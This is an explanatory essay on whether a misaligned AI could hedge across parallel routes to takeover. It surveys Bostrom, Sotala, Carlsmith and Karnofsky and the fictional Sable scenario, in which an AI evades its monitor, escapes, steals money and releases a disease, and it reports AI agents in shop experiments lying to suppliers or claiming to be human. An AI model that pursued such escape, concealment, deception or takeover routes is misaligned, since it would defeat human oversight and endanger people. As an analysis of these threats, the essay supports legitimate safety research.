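# Could a misaligned AI hedge across many routes to power?

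## What does it mean for an AI to hedge across several routes to power?

In the literature on AI risk, a takeover means that an AI system, or a group of them, gains control over humanity's future against human wishes. None has happened. Researchers and philosophers study the possibility because developers are building systems that plan and act with less and less supervision, and cannot fully predict what goals those systems will learn in training. One disagreement is over whether an AI attempting a takeover would have to rely on a single plan. Some writers think it could earn money, win human supporters and break into computer systems at the same time, and start again whenever something went wrong. More optimistic writers answer that each additional activity gives people another chance to notice.

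An AI hedges when it pursues several efforts to gain power at once, or keeps others in reserve, so that if one fails, another can still succeed. The phrase "many paths to takeover" can stand for four different claims, only two of which concern hedging.

### Misalignment and takeover

A misaligned AI is a system whose goals differ from what its developers intended in ways that affect how it acts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, describes two ways this can happen without anyone intending it. First, developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. Second, a system may draw the wrong lesson from its training. One agent was trained to collect a coin that was always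 in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

The qualifier "in ways that matter" is needed because, as Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, an AI that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would also be misaligned. Worries about takeover depend on much more severe misalignment. For example, an AI might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so highly that it outweighs that harm.

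Authors also disagree on whether misalignment is a property of a system's goals or of its behaviour. Hedging depends on goals, because a system that hedges pursues the same lasting aim by several routes. The Safety Report mentions an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and expose them. No one intended that output, so the behaviour was misaligned, but a system can produce such output without a lasting aim.

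Takeover is narrower than "loss of control", the term used in several official documents. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), uses the term for humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Safety Report reserves it for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Neither definition requires an AI to end up in charge. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) states that enough disruption could make humans lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, an AI that crippled the world's power grids and was itself destroyed as a result would have caused a loss of control but not a takeover.

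### Why power is supposed to be useful

The usual reason for expecting a misaligned AI to seek power is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), holds that certain intermediate goals would help an agent almost regardless of what it ultimately wants. Survival is one, since an agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal. Acquiring resources is another, because matter, energy and computing power can serve nearly any purpose. Backups are a simple form of hedging, and Bostrom listed backup systems among the uses of extra resources. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats a related suggestion, that AIs might make many backup variations of themselves in case humans deactivated some.

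Thorstad objects that the thesis conflates two claims: that power would help with many goals, and that many agents would therefore pursue it. Money would help him with many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An argument for takeover needs the still stronger claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalise part of this in 2021. In their model, power is the ability to reach valuable states in the future, and most reward functions, in a certain sense, favour keeping options open. Thorstad argues that this result does not establish the stronger claim either.

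Bostrom conceded that more resources may not be worth the effort to an agent that would find them hard to gather or hard to use, and that rivals complicate the picture. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers the further objection that specialised behaviour may typically serve an AI better than a general pursuit of power, but still treats the argument from misalignment to takeover as credible, though not established. Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), concluded that it is hard to justify great confidence either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

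People who debate hedging mostly take the AI's motive for granted and argue about the means. But a strong reason to want power is a reason to make one good attempt at getting it, and it takes further argument to show that the AI has reason to make several.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's term for enough power is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that an AI's lead, in technology and otherwise, is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (as quoted by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith). How large a lead that takes depends on the world the AI is in. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that a technology that would have allowed someone to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, since it may require safety from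 every existing or future attack.

An AI could do enormous damage without reaching that threshold. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, therefore adds the term "major strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to threaten a global catastrophe, meaning one that kills ten million people or more. He also points out that an AI might act early, even with a slim chance of success, if it expected a rival to overtake it.

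An AI with a decisive advantage would have little need to hedge. In Carlsmith's analysis, an AI that could take over very easily, by a wide variety of methods, would not have to weigh the costs of a failed attempt, because failure would be so unlikely. Hedging matters when an attempt may well fail. That is also when being discovered can hurt the AI's chances, so the optimists and the pessimists are arguing about the same kind of AI.

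### Four claims about "many paths"

A route is a kind of means to power, such as earning money, winning human support or breaking into computer systems. An effort is one particular undertaking along a route, and it can succeed, fail or come to light. A retry is a new effort made after an earlier one has failed. With these words the four claims are easy to state:

1. Many scenarios: a forecaster can imagine many courses of events that end in takeover.
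2. Many options: an AI has many workable plans and picks the best.
3. Parallel efforts: an AI runs several plans at the same time.
4. Retries: an AI tries again after failing.

An insurer might list the ways a burglary could happen on a street of ten houses, such as through an unlocked window, a copied key or a dishonest plumber. Her list may be sound even if each burglar in town knows only one trick, which works on only one house, and uses it only once. In that case there are many scenarios, but none of the other three claims is true of any burglar.

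Now suppose a master locksmith turns to crime. He can open any of the ten doors by methods the insurer has never heard of. She can only imagine a burglary with a crowbar, so her list has shrunk to one scenario. He has more options than he can use, but he picks the richest house, makes one attempt, and retires whether or not it succeeds.

A gang without a good plan might behave differently. It sends three members to three houses on the same night, each with a crowbar, because no single break-in is likely to succeed. These are parallel attempts by people who have no workable plan to choose from, and they give up for good if the police chase them away. Retrying takes even less planning, since a burglar who knows one back door can try it on Monday, fail, and come back on Thursday with the same crowbar.

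If three burglars each try to force a door, they are making three efforts along one route, because stronger door frames would stop them all. If one of them instead talks his way in as a gas inspector, the gang has a second route that stronger frames would not block. Counting an AI's efforts rather than its routes can therefore make it look better hedged than it is.

Only parallel efforts and retries are hedging, because only in those does the agent avoid relying on a single attempt. Efforts held in reserve are a borderline case between hedges and mere options. The locksmith has only an option if he knows he could open a second house, but he has hedged once he cuts a key for it in case the first house goes wrong, even if he never uses the key.

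Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), and Nate Soares, in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022, posted as So8res), both make disjunctive arguments, in which an outcome is likely, or hard to prevent, because any one of several things would bring it about. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts this with models in which several conditions must all hold, so the disaster can be no more likely than the least likely condition. A disjunctive argument is about the forecaster's scenarios, so it can be correct even if every AI in every scenario follows one plan to the end.

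Lists of scenarios do help defenders, because blocking one pathway leaves the others open. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds that anyone claiming to have lowered the overall risk must also look for weaknesses that several pathways share. Remedies can also conflict. Restricting access to the most capable models may help against some dangers but worsen the concentration of power, a trade-off central to the list in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026).

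Carlsmith's remark about an AI with "so many different paths available" is about having many options. He argues that such an AI could probably find a path compatible with whatever scruples it had. That could be true even if the AI followed only one path and couldn't recover if that path failed.

### Harm without a plan, and many separate plans

Some accounts of AI catastrophe involve many contributing causes but no scheming AI. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts the familiar decisive catastrophe with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes, among other things, a culture that machines increasingly produce for one another and that serves whatever objectives emerge from their interaction. Sienicki and Sienicki also allow that humanity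 could lose its influence through accumulated dependence, without a decisive incident. The Safety Report classifies over-reliance on AI as "passive" loss of control, separate from the active kind.

In the street comparison, this is the case in which residents stop locking their doors, the lamps go out and the neighbours gradually leave. The result may be as bad as a burglary or worse, but there is no burglar, so nobody is hedging. Evidence for this sort of harm is therefore not evidence that an AI would hedge. It is also no reason for optimism, because there is no hidden scheme to expose.

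The case of several unconnected AIs is harder to classify. Sotala describes a scenario in which many escaped systems each turn on humanity despite poor odds, because each expects its chances to be worse if it waits. Society would face many attempts, but no single AI would be hedging, since each would have staked everything on its own attempt.

Copies of a single model are harder to classify. Carlsmith thinks copies are more likely than unrelated systems to share long-term goals, though he adds that each might want power for itself. If the copies do share a goal and work together, it makes sense to treat the group as one hedger, because if one copy fails, the rest still pursue that goal.

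### The three replies

According to the Safety Report, some experts think catastrophic loss of control is implausible because monitoring will identify and prevent dangerous behaviour. This argument has three more specific versions that apply to hedging.

Compounding exposure means that the chance of at least one effort being discovered rises as an AI adds efforts or runs them for longer. This is an objection to the claim about parallel efforts, and it also applies to a long series of retries.

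The optimist appeals to both correlated detection and spillover. Detection is correlated when people tend to notice several efforts together or miss them together. Spillover occurs when discovering one effort leads people to find or stop others. The optimist can use these points to answer the claim about parallel efforts too, and they also apply to any options the AI was holding in reserve. But correlation can also count against the optimist, because defenders who miss one effort may miss them all.

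The third reply, which concerns the claim about retries, is that each failed attempt puts people on their guard and makes the next one harder.

None of the three matters much when a forecaster lists many scenarios or an AI has many options. Listing scenarios doesn't expose any AI to discovery, and an AI that considers a hundred plans but carries out one has still made only one effort that people could discover. To shorten the forecaster's list, an optimist has to argue about the scenarios themselves, for instance by showing that they all depend on a condition that is unlikely to hold.

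## Who has claimed that an AI would have many routes, and what exactly did they claim?

Two of the lists cited in this debate, by Joe Carlsmith and Holden Karnofsky, draw on a chapter of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In it, Bostrom asks which skills would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. Katja Grace's notes for an online reading group, *Superintelligence 8* (2014), list his six answers: improving its own intelligence, planning, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and making money. Bostrom calls these skills "superpowers" and counts an AI as having one only if it is much better at it than the rest of civilisation put together.

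Some of the skills could substitute for each other. An AI might escape human control by hacking or by manipulating someone, and it might get money by theft or by producing things people want. It could also use one skill to acquire another, such as using its talent for AI research to improve its social skills. Both points support the claim that such an AI would have many options.

Bostrom's takeover scenario still follows one plan, in four phases. Researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. The AI then takes over most of that work and becomes vastly more capable. Next it prepares in secret. In Grace's summary, it makes a "robust long term plan", pretends to be nice and escapes if it has to. Finally it acts openly, perhaps killing people first so that nobody can oppose it. A robust plan might include fallbacks, but the outline doesn't depend on any.

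The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, doubts that more intelligence would bring a matching increase in power. He points out that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, without giving any animal a matching increase in control over the world. A supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, more intelligent but not much more able to control us. If Davis is right, an AI could be far cleverer than people and still have few workable plans.

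### More scenarios than the classic one

Sotala worried that people had fixed on a single story, in which an AI becomes superintelligent, escapes from its creators and takes over. Critics could fairly object that too many specific details would have to come true for this to happen, so he described alternatives.

In 2016 Sotala set out four ways in which AIs could gain a decisive advantage. In a "hardware overhang", computers become very powerful before anyone knows how to use them fully, so a new algorithm could suddenly make it possible to run thousands or millions of AIs. In a "speed explosion", AIs design faster hardware, run on it, and then design the next generation sooner. In an "intelligence explosion", AIs design smarter AIs instead of faster hardware. In the fourth, businesses gradually hand jobs over to machines because machines do them more cheaply.

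Sotala stresses that these four are not mutually exclusive. A hardware overhang could start a speed explosion, and an AI that had slowly acquired power could later find a way to multiply it. That is a good reason not to treat them as rival forecasts, but it doesn't make them hedges, because they mostly help bring each other about rather than serve as substitutes.

Sotala adds more routes in his 2018 chapter. He argues that an AI would not need to be superintelligent if it had a "crucial capability", such as cyberwarfare, biological warfare or social manipulation, that the world's defences could not match. It would not necessarily have to escape either, because its owners might release it for profit, on principle or out of misplaced confidence. They might also keep it formally confined but follow all its advice, because the advice had never been wrong and nobody wanted to risk their job by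 ignoring it. In one of his examples, Google follows such an adviser, which also sabotages other people's AI projects, until nobody can stop the company.

Each example combines a few of these possibilities into one course of events, so the chapter, like Soares's 2022 essay, supports the claim about many scenarios.

Sotala's "major strategic advantage", the ability to cause a global catastrophe without necessarily winning, adds more scenarios. An AI that acted too early might kill hundreds of millions of people and fail, and the turmoil could make it easier for another AI to do worse. This would count as a second attempt only if the two AIs shared a goal. An AI that gambles early because it fears a rival also may not get a second chance.

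### Lists of what an AI could do

Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) takes almost the opposite approach to Sotala's, breaking the argument for catastrophe into six premises that must all hold. Carlsmith put the chance of all six coming true by 2070 at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in 2022.

He discusses routes to power under his fifth premise, that AIs' power-seeking would grow until it permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity, and lists eleven mechanisms. An AI might improve its own capabilities, hide its activities, hack, and gather computing power and money. It might take control of automated factories or weapons, hire or coerce people, influence politics, develop new technology, coordinate with copies of itself, and threaten or carry out destruction.

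Carlsmith included the list partly to show how difficult these routes could be. Hacking skills help an AI only if it can beat the defences in use at the time. Developing technology can require laboratories, workers and physical experiments, all of which people may notice. A modern chip factory costs billions of dollars.

The list also contains fewer separate routes to power than it has entries, because secrecy and coordination help with nearly everything else on it and are not separate routes themselves. An AI that was bad at hiding would struggle with most of the other mechanisms, however many it tried.

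The clearest case of hedging in Carlsmith's report is in a footnote. He imagines an AI that has made so many backup copies of itself that people could not destroy them all without a drastic step such as shutting down the internet. He offers this as an example of how people might have to share power with AIs, and does not say how likely it is.

He also finds it plausible that AIs will cause increasingly severe failures, such as stealing money or seizing infrastructure, that people manage to contain. But these could come from many unconnected systems, so a series of them would not show that any one AI was trying again. He expects strategically sophisticated systems to avoid attempts that are likely to fail. He discussed an AI's incentives in more detail in essays from 2024 and 2025.

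Karnofsky comes closest to describing an AI that hedges. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he supposes that AIs with roughly human abilities have decided, "for some weird reason", to overthrow humanity together. He argues that they could win by numbers alone.

His estimate assumes that training such a system takes 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The same amount of computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could instead use it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That number equals 5–10% of the world's working-age population, before the AIs have earned any money to rent more computers.

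A workforce of that size could do many things at once. Karnofsky pictures AIs that have secured some property of their own and are recruiting human allies, trading on financial markets, developing weapons, building robots and breaking into computer systems worldwide. They might divide themselves among many headquarters, some hidden on computers that people believed were doing ordinary work. If people found and closed one, the others could continue. People might hesitate to attack a headquarters they had found if it had enough weapons and allies to make an attack dangerous.

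Even so, the numbers only show that there could be enough AIs to run many efforts. Several hundred million copies could also work on a single plan, and Karnofsky doesn't compare the two strategies. He writes that AIs could "mix-and-match" their methods, but his example isn't a hedge, because each step prepares for the next. The AIs deceive people for long enough to recruit allies, then threaten people in key positions until they control some military resources, and then use those resources to set up a headquarters. If the deception failed, there might be no allies and no headquarters.

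In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs mostly do not make repeated attempts to take power. They behave well while their numbers grow, much as a discontented population avoids small, doomed uprisings until it sees a real chance of winning. He allows for scattered incidents in which people catch individual AIs stealing or exploiting security flaws, but supposes that the world keeps using AI anyway. He asserts this in passing, though an optimist who expects each failure to put people on their guard would dispute it. He calls this whole part of his essay "necessarily speculative".

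### The story of Sable

The most detailed picture of an AI running several efforts at once is fiction. In the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tell how an AI called Sable wipes out humanity. The blogger Scott Alexander summarised the plot in a review. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a list of the changes in a video retelling of the story, quotes passages that give further details.

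A company named Galvanic has trained Sable with a new technique that makes it smarter the more machines it runs on. As a test, Galvanic runs it on 200,000 GPUs, the chips used for AI, for sixteen hours to work on a set of hard mathematical problems. Galvanic has trained its AIs not to escape, told Sable not to work on improving itself, and set a smaller AI to monitor it. But Sable's way of thinking changes during the test, the safeguards don't detect what it has begun to consider, and it decides to escape.

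Sable solves a few of the problems. It could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproven conjecture in mathematics, but it doesn't, because a proof would attract more attention than it wants. It works out how to make its next round of training preserve its new aims, so that the weaker version Galvanic releases to the public will have them too.

After the release, the least closely watched copies of Sable find each other and begin to plan. From then on, Sable runs many efforts at once. Some copies steal the full model from Galvanic. Others steal cryptocurrency and rent computers with it to run a large, unmonitored Sable that directs the rest. Sable recruits human helpers, including people who think it is their boyfriend and want to prove their love. It uses the resources it has gathered to build robot factories and biological laboratories. It quietly sabotages other AI companies and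 breaks into Galvanic so that the company's next models are the ones it wants. It also makes specialised versions of itself that follow orders, including one for biomedicine.

Sable does not use its most dramatic options. It does not release a disease that would kill everyone, because it still needs people to keep the electricity on and maintain the data centres. It does not make itself as intelligent as it could, because it isn't sure that the result would still share its goals, and it needs more computing power to solve this alignment problem.

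Sable instead releases a disease that seems like a mild cold but gives people, on average, twelve different kinds of cancer a month later. In the crisis that follows, people give Sable enormous computing resources to search for cures, and put barely supervised AIs to work across the economy to make up for lost production. The virus keeps mutating, so they can never stop. Eventually Sable solves its alignment problem and becomes superintelligent. Once it has enough robots to run things by itself, or has invented nanotechnology, it no longer needs humans. It then kills those who remain, or they die as a side effect of its growing industry, for example because its waste heat boils the oceans.

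Sable has several efforts under way at once, but many of them are parts of one plan. The stolen money pays for the computers that run the instance of Sable directing everything else, so if the thefts had failed, the other efforts might have failed too. A few efforts do work as hedges. Either robots or nanotechnology would let Sable do without people, and helpers could supply some of what it would otherwise have to steal. No major effort fails in Alexander's summary, so it doesn't show whether Sable could have recovered from a failure.

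### "One route among many"

In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that Sable, the AI in their story, has many options and that the story "arbitrarily follows one route among many", all with the same ending. Their case doesn't depend on the plot, and they write in *Resources for Part II* on the book's website that the scenario "isn't a prediction". They say that ten or a hundred stories might have been more convincing, but they lacked the time and space.

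They sketch three other ways such a story could begin. Researchers might find a breakthrough in how AIs learn or remember. Progress might stall for years until someone discovered a better algorithm. Or AIs might improve steadily without a breakthrough, while people kept patching the ones that didn't quite do what they wanted, until the AIs were strong enough to succeed if they tried. They would also have accepted a story with many AIs. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI* they write that it hardly matters, later in the story, whether one AI or a group carries out the plan.

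Yudkowsky and Soares's remark about Sable's options is about what one AI could choose to do, while their alternative openings are about what a forecaster should expect. Neither implies that an AI would pursue several of its options together. The distinction matters for their challenge to sceptics to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well. In their experience, such stories depend on an AI that is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. An optimist could write one in which Galvanic discovers the cryptocurrency thefts and traces them to the rest of Sable's operation. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably answer that this Sable is too weak, and refer the optimist to the book's first part for their reasons, where they say the real argument is.

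Alexander, who thought the book impressive overall, objected that the plot has too many twists. Most of them follow from the new technique that lets Sable think much better on many machines. He sees that technique as an extra assumption that turns a world of many gradually improving AIs into one where a single AI suddenly becomes dangerous. He argues that Yudkowsky and Soares should defend the assumption if they think something like it is likely, because it is where they disagree with more moderate pessimists, and he can't see why it is in the story otherwise. Each secret copy, theft and disease that follows gives readers another chance to decide that the whole story sounds crazy.

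Alexander thinks a duller course of events is more likely, similar to *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write, in which an AI gradually becomes misaligned during internal testing and nobody corrects it. The company releases it for the usual reasons, and people gradually hand it control of the economy because that makes economic sense. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are still answering critics from around 2005, who insisted that nobody would be foolish enough to connect such an AI to the internet or to factories. He thinks companies will compete to make those connections.

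If he is right, an AI may need very few illicit efforts, since people would give it most of what Sable has to steal. It would also have less to hide and less reason to hedge. But Alexander notes that a gradual course gives AI companies some time to examine their systems and catch problems early. He believes Yudkowsky and Soares expect the companies to waste that time.

AI in Context's retelling partly answers his complaint about the new technique. Its Sable resembles a more capable version of today's language models and runs as many separate copies instead of one enormous mind. The story therefore doesn't depend on the new technique, but a retelling can't show that the remaining events are likely.

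### How much of this is an argument for hedging?

MIRI has also published an undated piece, *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), which suggests that an AI wouldn't hedge by trial and error. MIRI expects an AI to give people no cause for concern until it is confident that a first strike would succeed. Any visible activity before then would probably be a distraction. A decoy is an additional effort, but it can't replace the real plan if its only purpose is to draw attention away from it.

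Anyone arguing that an AI would run several efforts in parallel has to show that this works better for the AI than putting everything into one, even after counting the extra chances of discovery. Anyone arguing that an AI would retry has to show that it can survive a failure with enough left to try again, and that people won't respond in a way that makes the next attempt hopeless. The main texts compare as follows on these points.

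| Text | Many scenarios | Many options | Parallel efforts | Retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, as summarised in *Superintelligence 8* | One, in four phases | Argued from six skills | Not argued | Not argued |
| Sotala | Argued | Several kinds of capability | Not argued | Early gambles, but no second ones |
| Carlsmith, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* | Six joint premises | Eleven mechanisms, with obstacles | Backup copies, as an example | Expects capable AIs to avoid likely failures |
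| Karnofsky, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* | Two general types | Argued from numbers | Partly argued | Expects AIs mostly to wait |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Asserted in their notes on the story | Asserted in their notes on the story | Illustrated by Sable | Not shown |
| MIRI | Asserted | Asserted | Decoys | Expects AIs to wait until confident |

Nobody in the table makes a full argument for parallel efforts. Karnofsky comes closest. He gives a reason to think that AIs could sustain many efforts and describes how some might survive the loss of others. As for retries, the pessimists describe an AI that waits until it is confident of winning, and such an AI has little use for a second attempt. Retries make more sense for an AI that is too weak to win at once, or that misjudges its chances. Sotala's desperate AIs are close to this case, but he doesn't discuss what any of them would do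 after a first defeat.

The gap is partly a lack of detail. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) says that writers mostly describe the risk of extinction in vague terms and rarely explain step by step how today's AI systems could become a catastrophic threat. Sable's story has plenty of steps, but to judge whether hedging works, a reader needs to see an effort go wrong, what people find out as a result, and which of the other efforts survive.

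## What are the economic and technical routes, and how far do they depend on each other?

If one of an AI's routes to power fails, the AI can continue with another only if that route doesn't need what the AI has just lost. A gang that plans five burglaries around one van can't carry out any of them once the police take the van. To judge how well hedged an AI would be, it helps to ask what each route would yield, what the AI would need before starting it, and what traces it would leave.

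### Earning money

Money is the most flexible resource an AI could acquire, because it buys computing power, services and human labour. To earn money, an AI needs computers to run on, a way to receive payments and, for most businesses, people to do physical work. Since 2025 the start-up Andon Labs has let AI agents run small businesses, at first with Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude.

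In the first phase of an experiment, a version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. It looked for suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers. It lost money and claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and staff persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius". Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Claudius ran on newer models and could always see what it had paid for its stock. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which was among the most useful changes. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

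Claudius still needed a lot of help. It was ready to lock in a price for January's onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When it heard about shoplifting, it tried to hire a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic hadn't given Claudius a way to pay, so people had to approve every purchase. People also delivered the goods and stocked the shelves.

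In 2026 Andon Labs gave another agent more freedom. The company signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop at $7,500 a month and gave Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the stock, designed the logo and hired staff, but failed to schedule anyone for opening day.

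Etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that the shop took in roughly $20,000 in about five months. Rent for that period comes to $37,500, and Andon Labs owed Anthropic about $20,000 more for the use of the model. Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. A little over $60,000 of the budget remained. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports a larger loss, $62,000 after four months, but the two figures are so close that one article may have given the money left as the money lost, or the reverse.

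Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini. Mona arranged electricity, internet access, wholesale accounts and a permit for outdoor seating (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu needed. An Andon Labs employee suggested that Mona forgets old orders once they no longer fit in the limited text it can consider at once. In its first weeks, the café had $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000. By November 2026 it still made no profit. On most days it had fewer than ten purchases, and on many days Mona cost at least as much to run as the café took in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

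AI agents do much better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, and cope with late deliveries, refund demands and suppliers who try to cheat it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads the published ranking with an average final balance of $15,515. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The best model makes about a quarter of that. The record has been rising by about $822 a month. At that rate, the best model would need almost five more years to match the human figure, though the rate could change.

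The models' running costs are small compared with these balances. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the cost of a simulated year at $810 for Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol, a related model that finished with $14,428. Outside the simulation, Luna's revenue barely covered its running costs.

The simulated machine costs $2 a day to keep in place, needs no staff and has customers who follow a formula, so the simulation probably makes the models look more capable than they are. The shop may make them look less capable. Its founders never expected it to be lucrative, and an AI that chose its own business would probably avoid a boutique with a rent of $7,500 a month. It might prefer work it can deliver over the internet. The failures of Luna and Mona therefore show that current agents make poor shopkeepers, but they are weak evidence that AIs can't earn money.

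In the simulation, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 lied to a new supplier about its previous supplier's prices, understating them by about 21%. GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 also lied to suppliers. Lukas Petersson, one of Andon Labs' founders, has pointed to tests in which more ruthless models made more money. But dishonesty doesn't seem to be necessary to make money, because Andon Labs found that Astra, the most successful model, never lied. An AI that wanted to avoid attention would have good reason to be honest too, since two suppliers can expose a false quotation by talking to each other.

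### Owning and spending money

Luna owns none of the money it spends. Andon Labs signed the lease, supplied the card and formally employs the staff. Petersson told Business Insider that Luna sometimes struggled with permits, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). The company has also stepped in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law. Andon Labs says its businesses have no human "decision-makers", but Fortune (2026) points out that they still employ humans for physical tasks. When one of Luna's employees asked for a small advance on her pay, Luna offered to send it through the payment app Venmo, where it had no account.

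The law generally treats an AI as something that people own or use, not as a legal person that can own property, make contracts and go to court. An AI acting for itself would therefore need a person or company to hold its assets. That holder could keep the money, report the AI to the police, or obey a court order to freeze the account. Cryptocurrency partly avoids the problem, because anyone or anything with the secret key can spend it. But an AI could not sue to get missing coins back, and it would still need someone willing to sign a lease.

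A change in the law could remove this obstacle. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine that some countries grant robots legal rights after a debate over whether they are sentient. By 2030 in this story, robots join the workforce as legal persons, promising to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. They become the world's main producers and consumers, and most people eventually starve because covering farmland with solar panels is more profitable than growing food. Critch and Tsimerman don't present the story as inevitable, and no robot in it sets out to kill everyone. Still, AIs with such rights could gather property lawfully and openly, whether or not they meant to use it for a takeover.

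Any lawful business leaves contracts, bank statements and employees who remember what happened. Andon Labs also reads Luna's messages to its staff. But these records wouldn't necessarily alarm anyone, because an AI that ran an honest shop could earn its income openly and would have to hide only what it planned to do with the money.

### Hacking, outside copies and AI research

Breaking into computers could provide money, information and more computing power. It can partly replace earning money, since an AI that steals computing power doesn't have to pay for it. But its value depends on the defences, as Carlsmith pointed out, and skills that work one year may fail the next if defenders have used AI to find and fix their weaknesses.

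Hacking also leaves traces that are more dangerous to the AI than the traces left by running a business. A bank that has lost money has reason to look for the thief, while a customer who has bought a candle has no reason to investigate the seller. So a test in which an AI breaks into a simulated network with no active defenders can show whether it can get in, but not whether it could stay unnoticed or keep what it took.

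Copies that run outside the developer's control would protect an AI against a shutdown. To run one, the AI needs suitable hardware and its own weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. It also has to keep the hardware running, either by paying the bills or by using machines without their owners' knowledge. Moving the weights, renting machines and drawing power can each leave records with a different company.

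An AI that can manage each of these steps separately may still fail at the whole sequence. Suppose it has to obtain its weights, find hardware, start a copy and keep it running for a month. If it has an 80% chance at each step (an invented number) given that the earlier ones succeed, its chance of completing all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. So an AI can score high on individual replication tasks and still have a much lower chance of surviving outside.

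An AI that copies its weights also needs computers to run the copies. Karnofsky's several hundred million copies would need all the hardware used to train the model. An escaped copy on a few rented machines would need more money or more stolen computing power at each stage of growing to that number.

An AI that led research at an AI company would already have computing power. This is the only technical route on which people supply it willingly, though they can also withdraw it. The AI would first need the developer's trust. It could then speed up the development of more capable successors by doing the work well, and it might influence their goals, as the fictional Sable did. The developer can read the code, check the experiment records and test the finished model, but the AI might understand the work better than the people checking it.

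### Power plants, chip factories and self-sufficient AI

People also keep the electricity on and make the chips. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AIs might be able to do this for themselves. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems so well integrated with factories, mines, chip plants and robots that they could keep increasing their own numbers without human labour. If everyone died of a plague, these systems would run the power stations, repair whatever broke, and mine quartz to make new chips.

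Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee puts the chance that it happens within twenty years at less than 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

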